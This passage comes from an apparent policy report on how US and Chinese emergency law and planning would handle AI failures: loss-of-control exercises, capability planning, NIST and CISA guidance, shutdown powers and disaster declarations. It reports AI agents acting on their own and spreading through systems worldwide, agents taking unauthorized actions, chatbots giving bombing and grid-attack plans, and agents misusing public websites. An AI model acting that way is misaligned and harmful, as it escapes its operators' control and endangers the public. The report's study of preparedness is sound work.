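Another RAND team ran exercises about a much worse loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior advisers on the National Security Council. In the first half, they had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, without knowing who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

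The participants first had to decide whom to blame. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's help containing the AI agents if the agents were acting alone, and they could not easily do both. They identified some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

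Participants also wanted a plan for finding affected systems and shutting them down, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the capability to carry it out. The government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. Participants weren't sure the government could shut down selected systems, particularly because private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of the equipment.

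Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, most of them in one exercise. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The exercises also tested the federal response and left out the states. In Los Angeles, the mayor, fire department and hospitals would have been dealing with the attack from the first hour, and California's governor might have requested a declaration before the council met. RAND's list of departments that sent current officials does not include Homeland Security, which contains both FEMA and CISA. The exercises are therefore good evidence that senior officials would want a plan, but they do not show how that plan would connect with the response in Los Angeles.

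### Which capabilities a government would need

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 pilot that examined which government capabilities would be useful across many possible crises. Because experts disagree so much about the future of AI, the pilot did not start with the most likely disasters, as planners often do. FEMA has used a similar method, deriving a list of capabilities from 15 national scenarios, although 12 of those scenarios involved terrorism.

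The team collected just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. It listed 65 capabilities, each a combination of an action and its target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, the raters asked:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government deploy it in time without preparing specially?
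3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help, and how much harm might it do to others?

There was time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Up to 12 of those 13 were indispensable in loss-of-control scenarios, compared with far fewer in biological scenarios. A government with 11 of the 12 might still fail to handle a loss of control, so gradual improvement looks less useful than it would be for a flood.

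The classes also differed in how much governments could improvise. The team measured the gap between the capabilities that scenarios called for and those a government could deploy without special preparation. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but only 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyberattacks, where governments could rely more on existing institutions. This fits the United States, where every state has a health department and CISA has years of practice with cyberattacks.

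Coordination was useful in most of the scenarios but rarely decided the outcome. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the highest-ranked capabilities under nearly every strategy the team considered. But mobilizing institutions met the strictest test of effectiveness in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use met it in 32 percent. Naming a lead agency in advance is therefore worthwhile, but it probably would not stop the uncontrolled model.

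Mengesha and colleagues call their ratings "arguably underpowered" and say they consider the rankings tentative. The research team did the rating itself instead of asking a large panel of experts, and it rated no capability more than twice. The ratings are informed guesses where no government has faced such a crisis. Another team might choose different scenarios. The pilot also assumed a generally competent government and did not measure what the United States or any other country can do.

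The figure of 12 out of 13 needs particular care because it is the highest count for any loss-of-control scenario, and scenarios varied about as much within a class as between classes. It also doesn't cover the other 52 capabilities, so it doesn't show that a government needs about 60 of the 65. The difference between loss of control and cyberattacks is more believable than the exact numbers, because governments have had much more practice with cyberattacks, which is an independent reason to expect a difference.

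The team also pointed out that reporting laws such as California's SB 53 rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can find the source of the problem, contain it and repair the damage. An emergency office that learned of the uncontrolled model might not be able to do any of these things. The pilot's cheapest recommendations to carry out are to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check beforehand that it has working contacts at AI companies and their suppliers. Both would also help with the faulty update, even though an ordinary malfunction does not clearly belong to any of the four classes.

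### Federal preparations since 2024

Some of what Wasil and colleagues recommended has since happened, mostly in voluntary form. CISA (2025) published a playbook that January for sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. It describes how the agency will use reports and protect the information in them. CISA had refined it through two tabletop exercises, hosted by Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI.

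Another part of the system ended in 2025, when President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order requiring developers of powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Wasil and colleagues had counted on the order, though they thought it needed strengthening.

His administration published its own plan in July of that year. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a short section on incident response, with three actions:

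- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should work with industry to include AI in the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams. The equipment includes "fly-away kits" that a team can take to the scene.
- CISA should revise its cyber incident playbooks to cover AI systems, and agencies' security chiefs should have to consult their AI chiefs and other specialists.
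- Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials should encourage the responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

The plan also called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead a center for sharing information on AI security threats. It is unclear whether the center is operating or whether CISA has finished revising its playbooks. The think tank CNAS (2025) called the plan an ambitious foundation and urged the government to strengthen its ability to respond to incidents, notice new risks and adapt policy.

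NIST's work has gone furthest. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST planned separate work on each. The faulty update belongs in the second category, which includes operational failures in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure. NIST's plan is therefore one of the few pieces of federal planning that clearly cover a model doing its normal job badly. But NIST planned to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, so the work might still not cover wrongly stopped benefits.

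In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", as a September executive order requires.) It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise their operator's rules or safeguards. It advises companies to set severity levels, hold drills, prepare ways to shut agents down quickly and give outsiders a way to report problems. After an incident, companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

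The uncontrolled model would very probably count as a control incident. The definition avoids some of the problems with the law on cyber incidents, because it covers unauthorized actions outside computer systems and does not require harm to an outsider. The faulty update probably would not count, because a model that ranks a 911 call wrongly is still doing the task its operator gave it.

The practices also apply mainly to the companies with the agents, not to the people those agents might harm. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This concern is fair for a county clerk or a small hospital, which cannot make a developer follow a voluntary practice. But CISA has since issued guidance for organizations under attack that calls for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents,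 as Eddy (2026) reported in December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

A developer that wanted to report the uncontrolled model would have much better instructions now than in 2024. But most of the new guidance is for companies and cybersecurity staff, and none of it changes how a state requests federal aid, so a governor who heard about the model would still have little guidance on how to respond.

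### AI in China's national emergency plan

China has gone further in naming AI as a possible source of emergencies. Its national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

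The listing shows that China's leaders take the possibility seriously enough to put it in the same plan as natural disasters. It also gives officials a reason to watch for AI incidents, which could help with something like the faulty update, where the problem went unnoticed for nine days. But a list of things to monitor does not show who would take charge of a response, whether anyone has practiced one, or how a hospital would find out that its model was faulty.

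AI does not have its own category in the plan either. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes four types of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events. Each can have four levels of alert and four of response. Officials would presumably have to classify an AI failure by its effects, treating a poisoning as a health event and a factory explosion as an accident. US disaster law also does not mention AI, but its definition of an emergency is broad enough to include an AI failure without officials having to decide what type it is.

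In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee published more detailed guidance for companies that provide generative AI services. The guide divides security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and recommends automatically monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. China also requires providers of some public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so Chinese regulators may find it easier than a US governor would to identify which company to contact.

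Even so, Zhang and colleagues describe China's emergency preparedness for AI as underdeveloped. They are referring to measures that reduce the risk of catastrophe while companies are developing their models, not to how well Chinese emergency teams would perform. They found that existing rules deal mostly with harmful content and security problems, and they want developers to commit in advance to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to modernize emergency response by 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes the plan's tasks as workplace safety and disaster prevention, mitigation and relief, which China's emergency system already handles.

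## Proposals to change the process, and the case against them

Congress could change disaster law to cover AI failures, or officials could plan for them under current law. Some of these options come from people who had AI in mind, and others from debates about other problems, such as mass shootings, drought and cyberattacks.

| Option | Where the idea comes from | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
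| Widen the definition of a major disaster | Terrorism, and slow-onset disasters such as drought | The widest aid could cover more kinds of event |
| Create an AI declaration | The 2021 cyber law, and a proposal to bring cyber incidents into the Stafford Act | A cabinet secretary could release help without a governor's request |
| Let officials shut a model down | Bills and recommendations written for AI | The government could act on the cause |
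| Plan a Section 501(b) declaration and name a lead agency | An existing power, combined with research on AI crises | The president could act sooner and with less confusion |
| Keep the law and add AI annexes to emergency plans | Ordinary emergency planning, combined with research on AI crises | Officials would know whom to call and what to check |

### Widening the definition of a major disaster

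Western governors have complained that declarations suit sudden damage in one area. The Western Governors' Association's *Disaster Preparedness and Response* (2026) contrasts the "rapid-onset catastrophes" that the Stafford Act handles with slow disasters and cascading ones, in which one failure sets off another. Damage from slow and cascading disasters is hard to count, and they have historically received little aid.

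The governors want Congress to add slow-onset events to the definition of a major disaster and to create a new type of declaration for ongoing incidents. FEMA would also have to find a way to count damage without tying it to a single incident or fixed dates. States would get 60 days instead of 30 to request a declaration, with extensions to 90.

The resolution is about droughts, wildfires and storms, but much of it also applies to the faulty update, which did harm for nine days before anyone traced the cause. A longer deadline would help a state that needed weeks to find everyone who had received a wrong decision. Adding the term "slow-onset" would do little by itself, because an AI failure would still not be a natural catastrophe.

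The Congressional Research Service notes that an explosion that killed 50 people could qualify as a major disaster, while a truck driven into a crowd might not, even if it killed as many. Congress could add terrorism to the definition, but federal agencies define it in different ways, and some of their definitions depend on the attacker's motive, which has little to do with how much help the victims need. Adding AI by name would have a similar weakness, because a hospital with 200 misplaced referrals needs the same help whether an AI model or a badly written spreadsheet caused the error.

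Opponents also worry about "declaration creep", in which presidents declare major disasters for increasingly marginal events. Michigan's governor stretched the wording when he appealed FEMA's decision on Flint's contaminated water. He argued that the contamination resembled a flood because the qualities of the water had "flooded and damaged the city's infrastructure", and that lead entering water was a natural process. The appeal failed, but a looser definition would encourage more arguments like it.

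Congress could also change how FEMA measures severity, for example by putting a dollar value on each death. Using the Transportation Department's figure of $9.1 million, the Congressional Research Service calculates that the 49 deaths at the Pulse nightclub would count as about $446 million in damage. This method would capture harm from an AI failure that the per capita indicator misses. But an ordinary house fire could also pass the cost test, because a single death would put Wyoming over its indicator and nine would put California over. FEMA would need a separate and much higher threshold for deaths.

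A simpler change would leave the definition alone and offer more aid under emergency declarations. The Congressional Research Service suggests making SBA disaster loans available to businesses and households, and Congress could add disaster unemployment aid. A pharmacist who lost a month's sales could then get a loan without anyone having to decide whether a software failure was a catastrophe. The main drawback is cost, because every hurricane emergency would also qualify for the extra aid unless Congress limited it.

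### A declaration for AI

Bailey (2021), in *Networking Emergency Response*, a law review article, proposes bringing cyber incidents into the Stafford Act. Congress would amend the act to deal explicitly with infrastructure that depends on computer networks. FEMA would develop agreements between states that identify the most important systems in advance, and would promote three categories of incident for those agreements:

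1. local damage to computer hardware;
2. infected or destroyed parts of a network that stop separate systems from communicating; and
3. degraded software or computer logic.

The faulty update comes closest to degraded software. Bailey also criticizes lawmakers for concentrating on attackers and neglecting human error and bad design. One of the article's examples is the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, where a dam failed in 2005 after an off-site control center received incorrect readings. Covering mistakes as well as attacks would avoid the argument over whether the words "without lawful authority" in the 2021 cyber law exclude a vendor's own error.

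But a dam failure causes a flood, which can already qualify as a major disaster, and the article tests its proposal on a hypothetical hurricane. The proposal looks most useful when a computer failure accompanies physical damage, and the faulty update causes no physical damage.

An AI declaration modeled on the cyber one would not require physical damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security could add up harm across many states and release money without waiting for a governor's request. For the declaration to help with the faulty update, though, Congress would have to define incidents more broadly than the cyber law does and let the fund pay for nurses and clerks.

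The cyber declaration's record is a good reason for doubt. No secretary appears to have used it since Congress created it in 2021, and its fund has apparently gone unspent. A supporter could reply that standby powers cost little until somebody needs them, and that the CrowdStrike outage ended too quickly to be a fair test. Even so, Congress could get most of the benefit, without having to define AI, by amending the cyber law to include failures of authorized software and to pay for non-technical staff.

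### Power to shut a model down

Several recent proposals written for AI would stop a faulty model at its source, which neither Bailey's proposal nor a copy of the cyber declaration would do. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a briefing for corporate risk managers, describes two from the same week in November 2026. California's recommendations for new AI rules include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Neither was law when the briefing appeared, although California's governor-elect planned to start work with the legislature in January.

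A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill.

A more practical objection is that nobody has settled how such powers would work. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that it is unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Bureau of AI notes that the summaries of the two November proposals do not specify what evidence would count as an emergency.

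These details would matter in both worked scenarios. An order to the developer would not stop an uncontrolled copy of its model, so officials would need to give orders to the companies renting out the computers it runs on.

In the case of the faulty update, shutting down the model could also cause harm. Every hospital and 911 center using it would lose it at once, and those without a manual backup would be worse off than before. An order to restore the earlier version would be much safer. Bureau of AI advises organizations that rely on another company's model to work out what would happen if the government shut it down. A federal shutdown power would therefore make local contingency plans more important.

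### Planning a Section 501(b) declaration

A president can already declare an emergency without a governor's request if the responsibility is primarily federal. The White House could prepare for this by deciding which AI failures might qualify, drafting the legal finding and naming a lead agency. FEMA could write the work orders for other agencies in advance.

Much of the support for this proposal comes from people who wanted clearer leadership, not from advocates of Section 501(b) itself. Mengesha and colleagues, who ran the August 2026 pilot on AI crises, recommended choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis. The Western Governors' Association, writing about disasters in general, wants the administration to consider a lead agency to improve coordination. The COVID-19 response is the best argument for choosing a lead agency early, because the lead agency changed partway through.

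The obvious candidate for an AI incident is an Office of AI Security, which may not exist yet. An updated version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill that Bureau of AI describes, would create it.

The weak point is that the law gives a president little basis for using Section 501(b) when a private company's model fails in private hospitals, and careful drafting would not change that.

*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must act to control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. If Congress gave federal officials the main responsibility for stopping dangerous models, a president would have a better claim that responding to a failure was primarily a federal job. The SAFE AI Act might help a little, but one of its sponsors has described it as a minimum standard that would let states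 adopt stronger protections, so federal and state governments would still share the responsibility.

Until the law changes, a sensible plan would also include a draft letter inviting governors to request emergency declarations, modeled on President Trump's 2020 invitation to request major disaster declarations.

### Emergency powers before an emergency

Plans like these worry some people who think presidents already have too much emergency power. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warned in October that growing concern about catastrophic or existential risks from AI could normalize emergency powers, so that state and federal officials invoke them before any actual emergency occurs.

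The warning applies most strongly to a loss of control, in which officials would probably have to act before anyone was hurt. Much of the evidence would come from the developer or from intelligence agencies, so the public could hardly check it. It would also be hard to tell when the danger had passed, and officials might keep their powers for a long time.

This concern has some historical support. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) summarizes a new chapter in which two law professors argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive. Existing powers include shutting down or taking over communications facilities and freezing Americans' assets without a judge's approval, according to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). A president who wanted to stop an AI model might try to use one of these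 powers instead of waiting for Congress to write a narrower one.

People also disagree about whether an AI emergency has begun. Kornbluh (2026) wrote in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* on November 30 that "the AI emergency is upon us". Her evidence included a GAO test in which four leading chatbots gave investigators usable plans for a bombing and for attacking the power grid, in under 12 hours each. The test result is a good reason to want better safeguards, but it is not an emergency under the Stafford Act, because no state needed help that it could not provide itself. If officials used "emergency" as broadly as Kornbluh does, Frazier would have a strong case.

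However, disaster aid is less worrying than the emergency powers Goitein describes. A Stafford Act emergency declaration releases staff, supplies and money, but does not let the president close a company or seize its computers. The federal government also routinely acts before a hurricane causes any harm.

Frazier (2024), in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, examined how state governments could keep working after an AI emergency and urged other legal scholars to study related problems, so Frazier does not seem to object to planning itself. The dispute is mostly about when officials may use their powers and what limits apply.

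The best reply to Frazier is that officials will use emergency powers in a crisis whether or not anyone has planned for it, and may use them worse without a plan. The federal government has already come close to shutting down an AI model this way. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the order in effect caused a global shutdown, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale. The article also summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

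The order's effect was much broader than its wording, since Americans lost access too. A law written for the purpose could have let officials restrict a model more precisely, with a deadline and court review. But a prepared power is easier to use, so planning without limits could bring about what Frazier fears. *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, by Chachko and Linos, defends using emergency powers for a wider range of modern crises within a framework it describes as restrictive. The paper is not about AI, but the same combination would suit a shutdown power. Congress could state in advance what evidence officials need, make each order expire after a few days and require a judge to approve any extension.

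### The case for keeping the present process

Defenders of the bottom-up sequence can point out that people feel the effects of an incident locally whatever its cause. If a faulty model running on servers in another state delays an ambulance, the patient is still waiting in a particular town. Although the Western governors complain about declarations, they also argue that state, local and tribal governments know more than the federal government about local conditions and needs. Most of the useful work in the faulty update scenario was also local.

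The definition of an emergency is already broad enough to cover an AI failure. Presidents have declared emergencies for Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and for a broken water main in Massachusetts in 2010. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Obama declared one within two days, and FEMA paid just over $6 million, or 75 percent of the eligible costs of police and other responders across the region. It would be hard to argue that the same law excludes a failure of 911 software.

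Responders to an AI incident often have enough money. FEMA's response to the Pulse shooting shows how this might look. The agency refused Florida's request for $5 million, saying the state had not identified any direct federal help it needed to save lives or protect property. Instead, FEMA let the state spend $253,000 of unused homeland security grants on overtime.

An AI failure could easily be similar. In the first days, a county most needs to know which model has failed, which version the county is using and which decisions to check. A declaration doesn't provide that information. The public agencies whose websites Anthropic's agents misused in 2026 needed to be told about the misuse much more than they needed a grant.

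A business that lost money might not need a presidential declaration either. The SBA can offer working capital loans if a governor certifies that a disaster has caused substantial economic injury to at least five small businesses. The independent pharmacist might qualify if the SBA accepted a software failure as a disaster.

These arguments are persuasive, but a broad definition also makes decisions hard to predict. Florida's governor at the time, Rick Scott, called the refusal "incredibly disappointing", and his office listed other events that had received declarations, including the inauguration. A governor facing an AI failure could not be sure of getting a declaration either. FEMA could reduce the uncertainty without a new law by publishing examples of AI failures for which it would recommend an emergency declaration. It was working with the states on similar criteria before Y2K.

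The case for the present process is also much stronger for delivering aid than for dealing with the cause of an incident. Local knowledge and a broad definition do not make a developer withdraw a model. Someone could accept the whole defense and still want a federal power to order a withdrawal, since that power would not have to be part of disaster law.

### AI annexes to emergency plans

Officials could leave the law unchanged and add short AI annexes to the emergency plans they already have. A governor must activate the state's emergency plan before requesting a major disaster or emergency declaration, so an annex would fit into the existing sequence. A state annex could list who can tell state agencies to stop using a model, how to reach the main developers and which records to recheck first. A federal annex could name the lead agency and explain what FEMA would do with and without a declaration.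 FEMA's Y2K supplement is a precedent, and in 2024 Wasil and colleagues recommended emergency plans for AI with agreed triggers.

A separate annex may not be necessary. NEMA (2026), the association of state emergency managers, reported from its March meeting that states were giving more attention to "impacts-based" planning, which anticipates an incident's downstream effects. Such plans should already cover a 911 center that loses its software. They might miss a faulty model that keeps giving plausible answers, so an annex could focus on that.

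States also have some useful contacts to build on. A NEMA subcommittee represents 40 officials who serve as liaisons to businesses, and it is setting up a network of partners that includes the AI industry. If each liaison had a working phone number for the largest developers, states could find out about a faulty version days earlier. This would cost very little, but a developer that wanted to hide a fault could still refuse to answer.

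The usual problem with annexes is that people write them and then forget them. In 2020 the main federal pandemic plan was only two years old, but it did not provide for the role FEMA took on. Emergency managers are also busy. Montana's emergency management office found in listening sessions that its mission had expanded and that local officials had to adapt almost constantly to changing grant rules. A small county might write an AI annex to satisfy a grant and never open it again. Regular practice would help more than a longer document. For example, a dispatch center could turn off its model for an hour on a quiet morning to see whether staff can manage without it.

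### FEMA reform

The debate about FEMA's future could affect all of these options. The president's FEMA Review Council issued its final report on May 7, 2026, and the main House bill, the FEMA Act, would also reorganize disaster aid. Stienstra and colleagues found that the two differ in substance but would both give states more of the work. According to NEMA, as of March the bill had passed a House committee with strong support from both parties but had no companion in the Senate, where leaders were waiting for the council's report. Congress was still considering the bill in early September. The Congressional Research Service reports that other bills propose changes ranging from making FEMA a cabinet-level agency to abolishing it and giving states block grants. Congress could also restrict FEMA's work on incidents that have no declaration, which would remove a source of help that many AI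 incidents might need.

Moving work to the states makes some sense for consequence management. A state with a block grant might be able to pay caseworkers to reread files without waiting for the president, though the GAO has found that states still rely heavily on FEMA and other federal agencies. The case is weaker for source response, because one model can serve customers in every state. If California gained the power to order a shutdown and used it on a developer based there, a hospital in Maine could also lose access to the model, and Maine's governor would have no formal say. Only federal law could give one official the authority to weigh the effects on both states.
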